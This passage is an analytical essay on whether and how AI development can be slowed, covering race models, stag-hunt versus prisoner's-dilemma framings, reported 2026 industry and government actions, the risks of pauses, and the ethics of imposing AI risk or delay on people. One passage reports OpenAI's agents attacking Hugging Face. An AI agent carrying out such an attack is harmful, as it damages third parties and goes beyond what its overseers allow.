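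This is harder to apply to groups than to the man with the rubbish. Congress has 535 members, and none of them can try on behalf of the rest. A senator who wants a slowdown faces the others' unwillingness as a fact about the world, and can at most try to persuade them. Gilabert uses the term "dynamic duties" for obligations like this one, which require changing the circumstances so that a good outcome becomes achievable.

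Anyone planning for AI should still consider what developers will actually do. In an example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. He could accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he will never get round to it. An editor who knows this should ask someone else, even though the professor has no excuse. Similarly, a safety researcher who expects developers to refuse a 30 per cent tax has good reason to look for a method with a 5 per cent tax. So the argument's first step supports working on low-tax methods, but not only on those, since researchers may not find one in time and other people can work on making developers accept a higher tax.

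### How a race produces the limit

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) offers a simple explanation of why companies that say they want to slow down keep going, even if slowing down is a choice. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

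A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity, which is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader is ahead in skill by Δ, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stays behind only if es is no greater than Δ, so the safest the leader can be and still win is

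s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

To the leading team, Δ/e (the skill gap between the top two teams divided by enmity) looks like a fixed limit on safety, because the team would lose if it chose any more. But the limit depends on the number of teams and how much they dislike one another. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete, the chance of disaster averages 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five, because the average gap between the top two shrinks as more teams compete. Halving enmity lowers the two-team figure to 42 per cent.

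Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If neither of the two teams knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent instead of 67. Teams that know they are evenly matched cut safety almost to nothing. This finding is in tension with proposals to make companies publish more about their progress, but teams in the model can't reach an agreement, so they can use information only to compete. An agreement to slow down would need inspectors, who would have to learn some of the same information.

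The model is a large simplification in which teams choose their level of safety once, the winner takes everything, and each added point of safety reduces speed by a point. It doesn't fit InstructGPT, which training made both safer and more useful.

In a later model, from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, 2023), each developer divides its spending between safety and performance, and the price of compute varies. When the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only if extra resources raise performance faster than they raise safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, but subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes things worse. A government can therefore move the limit, though possibly in the wrong direction. Because the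 results come from solving the model for chosen values, a government can't use them to determine which case it is in.

### Burning a lead

In the first of these models, the developer that is ahead slows down and spends the time on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." The developer can do this without a treaty or anyone's permission. According to the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, Anthropic had a model called Mythos in February 2026 but held it back until June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up a large part of a several-month lead.

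The time available is only as long as the lead, which for one company is a few months. It may be shorter if everyone speeds up to gain a lead they can use this way. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* applied the same idea to countries. By denying authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them, democracies would gain a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He thought the buffer could last a few years at most, because those states would then make their own chips.

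A developer acting alone can also drop out, which means slowing down even though it will fall behind. Carlsmith gives several reasons why a company might do this, including that it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, whatever others do. The company could then put its resources into safety research for everyone to use. But the remaining developers would still pose the danger, and they might be the less careful ones.

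A careful company can also try to change how much its rivals are willing to give up for safety. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is believable for measures like publishing a risk report, but a rival seems less likely to give up six months of progress for a few job candidates.

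### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported on the July letter from AI company employees and called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. If AI development works this way, promises to slow down achieve nothing unless someone enforces them.

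Carlsmith thinks it may be a stag hunt, which is easier to escape. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather stay if the others will, and leave if they won't.

In his example, your country and a rival can each rush to build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the future. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival shapes the future. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 per cent, and otherwise the future lies somewhere between what the two would have chosen.

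To see which game this is, we have to say how much you would mind the rival winning. Let extinction be worth 0 to you, a future shaped by your country 1, and one shaped by the rival 0.5. The compromise is then worth 0.75. If both rush, suppose that each is equally likely to get there first. Your expected results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
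| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the rival holds back, holding back is also better for you, since 0.675 is more than 0.50. If the rival rushes, it is better to rush too. This is a stag hunt, and mutual restraint can last without enforcement if the rival sees things the same way. Holding back is the better bet as long as you think the rival is at least 46 per cent likely to do the same.

If you gave the rival's victory a value of 0, the compromise would be worth 0.50 and mutual restraint 0.45. Rushing alone would still be worth 0.50, so you would rush whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one when you value a future shaped by the rival at more than about a ninth of one shaped by your own country. That threshold is an enmity of 0.89 in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, so two countries can dislike each other a great deal and still both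 prefer restraint.

How much restraint reduces the risk matters just as much. If going slowly cut the risk only to 40 per cent, rather than to 10, mutual restraint would also be worth 0.45, and countries would again face a prisoner's dilemma. Productive safety research during a delay therefore makes it easier for countries to agree on one.

Carlsmith mentions a third possibility, in which rushing is never the better choice. If both countries built superintelligence and each system could independently kill everyone, the chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Rushing against a rushing rival would then be worth about 0.15, less than the 0.20 for standing aside.

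All this assumes that both sides believe the risks are real. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe sees nothing to gain from restraint, will race whatever others do, and wouldn't want an agreement even if it were perfectly enforced. Carlsmith points out that this situation is worse than either game. Evidence of danger can therefore produce some of the restraint that a treaty would, provided the other side finds it convincing.

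The behaviour of AI companies so far doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The employees wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which would be true in either game. Behaviour in the two games would differ only if one side could verify that the other had stopped. According to Axios, Anthropic called in June for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause. Tech Trenches dismissed the company's offer to slow down if every rival did, describing it as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep. That would be right in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a sincere company would make exactly this offer, though an insincere one could make it just as easily.

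Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a way to make such offers concrete. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause related work until they all had adequate safeguards. No company would have to stop alone, and the pause would depend on a test result rather than a chief executive's discretion. Competition law may get in the way, because agreements between rivals to produce less are generally suspect. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

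### What happened in 2026

Amodei's views changed enough during 2026 to make a useful test of whether the costs are choices or fixed limits. In his January essay he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", and saw room for only "a slight moderation". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world held back, he thought, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody had a way to make them stop.

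Amodei did qualify this earlier in the essay, writing that there was a decent chance much stronger action would one day be warranted, given better evidence of concrete danger. A reader on the LessWrong forum asked why he was so sure about the rest. Amodei had criticised pessimists for treating AI misalignment as inevitable because of a neat theory, and the reader thought that predicting whether countries could cooperate was about as hard as predicting misalignment.

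The employees' letter came in July, though Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it didn't call for an immediate slowdown. Altman told reporters that week that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. By early September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was writing that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

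On 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace". His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a similar attack by a more capable swarm could be catastrophic. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

Neither reason has anything to do with feasibility. Chinese developers hadn't fallen further behind, and nobody had invented a way to enforce a treaty. What had changed was how dangerous he thought AI was, and so how much he was prepared to pay to make it safer. That suggests that at least part of what looked like a limit in January was a price. (Only part of it, since he still rejects a pause.)

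His rivals agreed quickly. Business Standard reports that Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models before release, and that Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body. If the obstacle was that each company was waiting for the others to agree, it should have been gone by mid-September.

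AI development slowed very little. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that month that no company had named a model it would delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. On 29 September the companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

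Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run was the clearest sacrifice by a company that autumn. Amodei called it very substantial for such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the figure. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the news, but index funds had to buy them that day, so it's hard to know how investors judged the delay.

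So the prediction in the first step of the argument was fairly accurate. Even companies whose leaders wanted to slow down gave up little while their rivals were free to carry on.

In June the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspension lasted several weeks and that officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Delaying a release is easier than limiting research, but the government used powers it already had, and neither company could refuse on the ground that a competitor would get ahead.

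Politicians mostly chose not to go further. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". KDLG's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies didn't need the government to tell them to slow down and should do so if they wanted to. In the same remarks he ruled out a moratorium, saying the country would lose its edge to China. The companies say that only a law can bind all of them. Both sides describe a slowdown as possible, but each leaves it to the other, and it doesn't happen.

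We can't tell from this whether Congress would succeed if it tried. It acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and in the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, so it can make large sacrifices at short notice. Democrats take control of Congress in 2027. They may find some Republican support for limits on AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but would still have to deal with a president who prefers the industry to police itself.

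### How a pause can backfire

A slowdown can be within a government's power and still be a bad idea. Bostrom lists several ways a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

If a careful country stops developing superintelligence, a less careful one may build it instead. In Carlsmith's example, that raises the chance of extinction from 50 to 60 per cent, and the careful country also loses its say over the future. This is the best argument against stopping alone, and it gets stronger the closer the rival is to building superintelligence.

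Hardware may accumulate during the pause. Suppose that the remaining research would take 18 months, that compute doubles every six months, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario. If developers stop research for a year while their chip stock keeps growing, then resume at full speed, they finish in about month 23, so the twelve-month pause delays them by only five months. Worse, they now make 18 months of progress in 11, with less time to examine each model before the next. A government could avoid this by also limiting the pace after the pause, but it would have to maintain that limit when companies were most impatient.

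The pause may also never end. A permanent ban on advanced AI would deprive people alive today of their chance of much longer lives, and for someone who counts future generations it could be nearly as bad as extinction. On that view, a pause that cuts the risk of extinction by two percentage points isn't worth having if its chance of becoming permanent is more than about 2 per cent.

Carlsmith also worries that a slowdown across many countries would give a great deal of power over the world's most important technology to whoever checks every large data centre and decides who may go ahead. A company that slows down by using up its own lead doesn't require such an overseer. He thinks a clumsy slowdown could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Even so, he wants governments to build the means to slow AI down, so that they can use them if the evidence becomes more worrying.

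Lifland agrees with Amodei that China poses a danger but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race regardless, he thinks American companies should resume and go as slowly as they can without losing. This plan risks some of the American lead because the two countries might be in a stag hunt. If they aren't, the lead will be smaller when the race resumes, which also makes Δ/e smaller.

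### Is slowing a technology unusual?

Many people in AI safety used to dismiss the idea of slowing AI down without much thought. In December 2022, before any of the calls for pacing, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) set out to answer them.

Grace argues that people hold back valuable technologies all the time, contrary to the common claim that nobody can. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Some countries could presumably gain an advantage from genetically altering people, yet hardly any have pursued it, even without a treaty. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

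Economic forces also seem weaker in practice than in theory. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial disease was killing some 300,000 Americans a year. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat every pressure as infinitely strong, so a rule that wouldn't stop every dangerous project seems worthless to them. But a rule that stopped most of them for three years would still be worth having for the delay.

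People often coordinate without anything like a world government, though some claim that coordination on AI would require one. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody wants to. Similarly, if superintelligence would probably kill whoever built it, building it is in nobody's interest, and the main job is to make sure that everyone knows this. Social disapproval can also be enough. Some people would like to wear Victorian clothes in the street, but hardly any do, because it would look odd. Researchers, investors and chip makers could come to regard some kinds of AI work in much the same way.

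I think the analogy with cloning is weaker than it looks, at least as evidence about AI in 2026.

A country that altered its citizens' genes would wait decades for any advantage, whereas a better AI model brings in money within weeks, and armies want it too. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market's value now depends on expectations about AI. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI than genetic engineering is, and most countries that could have built them didn't. But the great powers did, and those countries matter most for AI.

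Some of Grace's examples also support Bostrom's fear of a pause that lasts too long. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is good evidence that a government can hold back a valuable technology for 30 years, but it also suggests how hard it can be to start again.

Grace's strongest point is that persuading a few companies and governments to wait is not obviously harder than designing a superintelligence that is safe for all time. Both are very hard, yet for years people who thought they might solve the design problem regarded persuasion as hopelessly unrealistic. She argues that slowing down deserves the same kind of effort, though she doesn't claim it will work.

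Part of that effort has to come early. Inspectors need ways to tell what a data centre is doing, and the employees' letter says the world doesn't yet have them. Engineers and diplomats may need years to develop and agree on such tools, so if a government waits until it wants a pause to start this work, it could be too late to have one.

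## What is owed to people who did not choose

Pausing AI development and racing ahead both leave some people worse off, even if the pause works exactly as planned. Most of these people have no say in the decision. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, worries that self-driving trucks will take his job and says of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

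Fast progress exposes people like Theusch to the risk of catastrophe and to smaller losses such as unemployment. Delay harms people who die of diseases that AI might have cured, or who stay poor for longer. People who are not yet born have a great deal at stake and can't be consulted, though philosophers dispute whether someone who may never exist can have a claim. Among people alive today, the roughly 2.4 billion children under 18 would lose the most years of ordinary life in a catastrophe, but they can't vote.

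Delay and haste can both harm the same person. A woman waiting for a cancer drug loses if AI comes late, but also if it comes early and kills everyone.

### Two people, one launch date

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. One person has 10 expected years left and another has 60. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, worked out earlier for the average person, can be applied to each of them separately:

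t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

For both people, p₀ is 0.2, r is 0.223 and m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400. The older person's present death rate, m₀, is 1/10, so the expression in square brackets is 0.2 × 0.323/0.0993, or 0.65. Because this is below 1, the older person should want the launch today. The younger person's present death rate is 1/60, so the expression is about 3.0 and the best wait is 4.9 years. By then the risk has fallen to 6.7 per cent.

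| | 10 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to see a successful launch, if it happens today | 80% | 80% |
| The same chance, if it happens in 4.9 years | 57% | 86% |
| Life expectancy, if the launch is today | 1,120 years | 1,120 years |
| Life expectancy, if the launch is in 4.9 years | 802 years | 1,208 years |

Waiting takes 318 years of life expectancy from the older person and gives the younger one 88. Launching today therefore produces more years in total if there are three younger people for each older one, but waiting produces more if there are four. The older person loses the same amount by waiting in either case, so we can't work out from the total what anyone owes that person for the loss.

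Real people differ even more, because death rates rise with age. In a rich country, someone with 10 years left is about 78 and has a yearly death rate closer to 4 or 5 per cent than 10, which would justify waiting about a year. A healthy 20-year-old there already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting a decade.

### Who gains from haste

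Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people should. The old and the sick may not live to see a later one. People with hard lives have less to lose from a risky launch and could gain more.

He also argues from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. If the people who gain from haste are also the worst off, a society that gives them priority should launch sooner than it would if it only maximized total years. In the example with four younger people, launching today becomes the best choice again if the older person's years count for a fifth more than anyone else's. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so poor countries may not want a later date even though their populations are younger.

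Bostrom rejects the idea that the young are worse off, and so have a stronger claim, simply because they have lived less. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without treatment, and there is only one dose, which would let either of them live to 50. Their claims seem equal to him. He finds it more plausible to judge who is worse off by comparing whole lifespans, and estimates that in rich countries people of about 80 have the shortest lifespans, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress.

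That estimate depends on the medical progress. At today's death rates, an 80-year-old can expect to reach a greater age than a 20-year-old, because the 80-year-old has already survived the risks of the years in between. Most of Bostrom's timing models assume that death rates stay the same until the launch, and under that assumption young people can expect to die at a younger age than old people.

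The "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to a life, also favours the young. The old then have little to gain from a launch, while the young might lose decades that most people get. Bostrom's reply about the illness and loneliness of old age works well against the claim that later years are worth little. It works less well against the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which he mentions only in a footnote. On that view, someone who dies before reaching a normal age has missed out on a fair share of life. A 20-year-old could therefore object to risking her first 78 years to give a fit 78-year-old another century, even if the older person has every reason to want it.

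The argument about the poor has a different weakness, because it holds only if they receive the treatments. Bostrom sets aside which countries and people would benefit most. Combination drugs made HIV survivable in rich countries from 1996. The World Health Organization estimated that at the end of 2003 about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, roughly one in 50 of those who needed them. Poverty gives people a reason to want AI early only if they expect to share in what it produces.

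### A ward instead of a patient

Bostrom's heart patient weighs a personal risk against a personal benefit and can refuse the operation. Humanity is more like a ward of 100 patients. The surgeon, who owns shares in the company that makes the equipment, can only treat them all at once, with the same result for everyone. Without the treatment, ten of them will die within a few years. The other 90 have decades left, and some of them feel perfectly well.

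Launching an AI system and waiting both impose something on people who object, so a rule that required everyone's consent would forbid both. If the only treatment that could save ten people would also affect 90 others, no hospital would let the ten consent for the 90, but it would be strange to let any one of the 90 veto the treatment.

Doctors operate without consent on unconscious patients if the operation is in the patient's interest and can't wait. That exception might cover infants and the unborn, but it doesn't cover several billion adults who could answer if asked. Since they won't all give the same answer, they can reasonably demand a fair way of deciding and a justification that takes account of what each of them stands to lose.

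### When 97 per cent means two different things

In the simplest of Bostrom's models, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk can instead be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader on the LessWrong forum based an objection on this. If a launch has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person 1,400 years, each person can expect 0.03 × 1,400, or 42, years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Each person can also expect 42 years if the launch is certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years each. The model therefore scores the two launches equally, although almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 7.8 billion people so that 240 million could live for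 14 centuries.

The problem also arises when the risk is less extreme. The launch that is best for the average person in the running example carries a 9.8 per cent risk, and it scores the same as one that is certain to kill about 780 million people.

Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the totals match. He added that a lottery with equal chances still produces very unequal outcomes, which some people object to in itself.

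There is something to this. When everyone shares one fate, nobody enjoys a long life at the expense of neighbours who died for it. The philosopher Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), gives another reason to treat the cases differently. Imagine a lottery that picks a few children for a deadly medical experiment, which will produce a cure for a disease that threatens them all. Every child's chances are better with the lottery than without it. But once it has picked someone, the experimenters have to kill a particular child who now has nothing to gain, and Frick argues that each stage of a plan has to be justifiable to the people it affects. Launching a system that might kill everyone involves no such stage. (Nor would a system that killed 97 per cent of people at random without anyone doing the picking, so his argument condemns only the version in which humans choose the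 victims.)

If we care at all about humanity continuing, though, the shared risk is worse, because it could end in extinction. Under the other risk, the 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild.

A policy isn't wrong just because it is certain to harm some people. If ten million children receive a vaccine that kills one in a million, about ten will die, and parents accept this because the disease would kill far more. The forum reader's objection shows that average life expectancy can't be the only test of a launch, but it doesn't settle how large a shared risk must be to be unacceptable. To answer that, we need an account of when anyone may put other people at risk.

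### When one person may endanger another

Every driver puts strangers at some risk, and we don't usually consider this wrong. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes the standard distinction between recklessness and negligence. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and someone who never has them checked is negligent. Frontier developers can hardly claim not to know of the risk. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A company that knows of such estimates is reckless if its precautions are inadequate, but philosophers have no agreed figure for how much risk is too much.

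Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered letting people do risky things to others as long as they paid for any damage. One of his objections was that this would cause fear. If anyone may break your arm for a fee, you will worry even if nobody ever does, and you won't be paid for the worry if your arm is never broken. AI already causes such fear. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If AI did cause human extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

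Nozick also thought that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety may owe something to those whom the ban badly disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is not allowed to drive. He meant this for activities that matter in ordinary life and that most people remain free to do, so a company that wanted to build superintelligence would have a poor claim. The principle doesn't strictly apply to a patient who would have been cured without the delay, because the ban doesn't restrain the patient. But the reasoning behind it seems to apply, since the patient bears a heavy loss for other people's safety.

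The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, which can be overridden only under certain conditions. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because drivers put one another at risk and all benefit from being able to drive. A farmer who has never used a chatbot and owns no AI shares is not part of such an exchange, because she bears the risk of AI without imposing any on others.

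A delay can fail the same test, because waiting 4.9 years lowers the older person's chance of a long life from 80 to 57 per cent. However, Hansson looks at the whole system rather than each decision, so a society that made its old people wait for AI but paid for much more research into the diseases of old age might still be offering them a fair exchange.

Contractualists hold that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and they usually compare people's objections one by one instead of adding them up. In an example by T. M. Scanlon, who developed the view, heavy equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many viewers there are. By the same reasoning,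 a slightly higher income for billions of people can't justify exposing anyone to a serious risk of death.

The two-person example suggests that contractualism does not favour caution about AI. If the strength of an objection is measured by the person's expected loss, the older person has the strongest one, because they lose 318 years by waiting. No number of younger people, each gaining 88 years by waiting, could outweigh that objection.

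Contractualists also disagree about when to measure objections. Some compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Others, such as Sophia Reibetanz in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), argue that if we know a policy will kill someone, we shouldn't shrink the victim's objection to almost nothing just because we don't yet know who it is. The disagreement matters little for a launch that kills either everyone or nobody, since everyone faces the same risk, but it matters a lot for delay. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying during a one-year wait, which sounds like a weak objection. But about 62 million people will die in that year, and if AI would have saved some of them, their objections count in full on Reibetanz's view.

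A 78-year-old who dies during the delay has lost either 10 ordinary years of life or 1,400 hoped-for ones, depending on whether missing a benefit is as bad as suffering a harm.

### Withholding help or blocking a rescuer

Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to throw him a rope. If delaying AI only withholds help, the people harmed by the delay have a weaker complaint than the people a reckless launch would kill.

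*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as saying in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Calling it murder is absurd when a company holds back its own model for another month of tests. The company is withholding its own help, and nobody is entitled to its next model, though it may have a duty to save lives when it can do so safely and with little sacrifice.

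A legal ban is different from choosing not to build AI oneself, and here Andreessen is partly right. A government that forbids others to build AI is stopping people who would have helped, like someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns.

But there are limits to what rescuers may do to bystanders. In an example by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the road. He must stop, and a police officer who made him stop would not be murdering the five. When a rescue would only put bystanders at risk, whether it is allowed depends on how large the risk is. We would not send out an ambulance that had a one-in-five chance of killing the whole town, but we let ambulances break the speed limit because the danger to pedestrians is small and any of them may need an ambulance one day.

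A ban on superintelligence could protect people at first and later keep them from getting help. At a 20 per cent risk, the government is stopping a technology that could save some people but would endanger everyone. If safety work later made the risk trivial and the government kept the ban, it would wrong the people who died for lack of treatment. It would wrong them from the first day if the ban were broad enough to cover harmless medical software.

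### What slow drug approval cost

People have had this argument about medicine for half a century. Regulators hold back new drugs until companies show that the drugs work and are reasonably safe, and some patients die before they can get a drug that would have saved them.

In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Dale Gieringer compared the United States with countries that approved drugs sooner. He estimated that the American delay led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the extra caution prevented about 5,000 casualties, or at most 10,000. On these figures, delay did at least twice as much harm as it prevented, and perhaps 24 times as much.

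Later evidence supports the same conclusion. A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that quicker access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs approved under the new system took away at most about 56,000.

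Officials who approve a dangerous drug can expect angry hearings and photographs of the victims, but they usually hear nothing when they approve a good drug two years late, because the people who died waiting didn't know it would have saved them. The victims of an AI delay would be just as hard to identify, which is the best reason to take the drug evidence seriously.

It has several limits, even as evidence about drugs. Once we know a drug is good, it is easy to count the lives it would have saved, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that a heart drug called practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. It was already on sale in Britain, where it damaged some patients' eyes so badly that its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000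 babies worldwide, and few of them were American because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data.

The right amount of caution also varies with the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. The usual standard accepts a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. The paper calculates that this figure should be about 25 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and under 2 per cent for prostate cancer. The two people in the earlier example differ in a similar way, although a regulator can set a separate standard for each disease but not a separate launch date for each person.

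The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest on consent and reversibility, the points that matter most. A bad drug mainly harms people who chose to take it, and regulators can withdraw it after the first deaths. Superintelligence would endanger even people who had refused it, and the mistake might be impossible to correct. Forbidding a dying woman to try an unproven drug is paternalistic, because it protects her from her own choice. Stopping a company from risking everyone's life protects third parties, which is among the least controversial uses of law. So someone could think the FDA is far too slow and still want a long wait for superintelligence.

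### What risk and pace people accept

A survey of 933 Australians came closest to asking the questions in Bostrom's models. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. That is a reduction of 0.45 percentage points a year, which by Carlsmith's figures is too little to justify the wait for someone who counts only people alive today, but more than enough for someone who counts civilisation's survival. A majority supported even a 50-year delay, though most of them would die before it ended.

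About half of the Australians surveyed refused to accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 more years would justify a risk of up to 33 per cent. Häggström predicted that people would reject such bargains, and about half did. Some of those who refused may care about later generations, and others may be more cautious about their own lives than the models assume. It is also easier for people to accept a delay when they are answering a survey than when they are ill in hospital.

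American polls from the autumn of 2026 show majority support for slower AI development. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) puts the share who think so at 64 per cent, against 8 per cent who think it is too slow. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55 per cent said slowing AI down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. But few people want to stop it altogether. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans expect medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI and think the country has to compete with China.

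Poll answers depend on the choices offered. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. When the only other choice was no rules, they chose a temporary ban by 63 to 17. People may also not see the issue as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27 per cent of voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Resignation could be part of the reason. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, half of Americans expected someone to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

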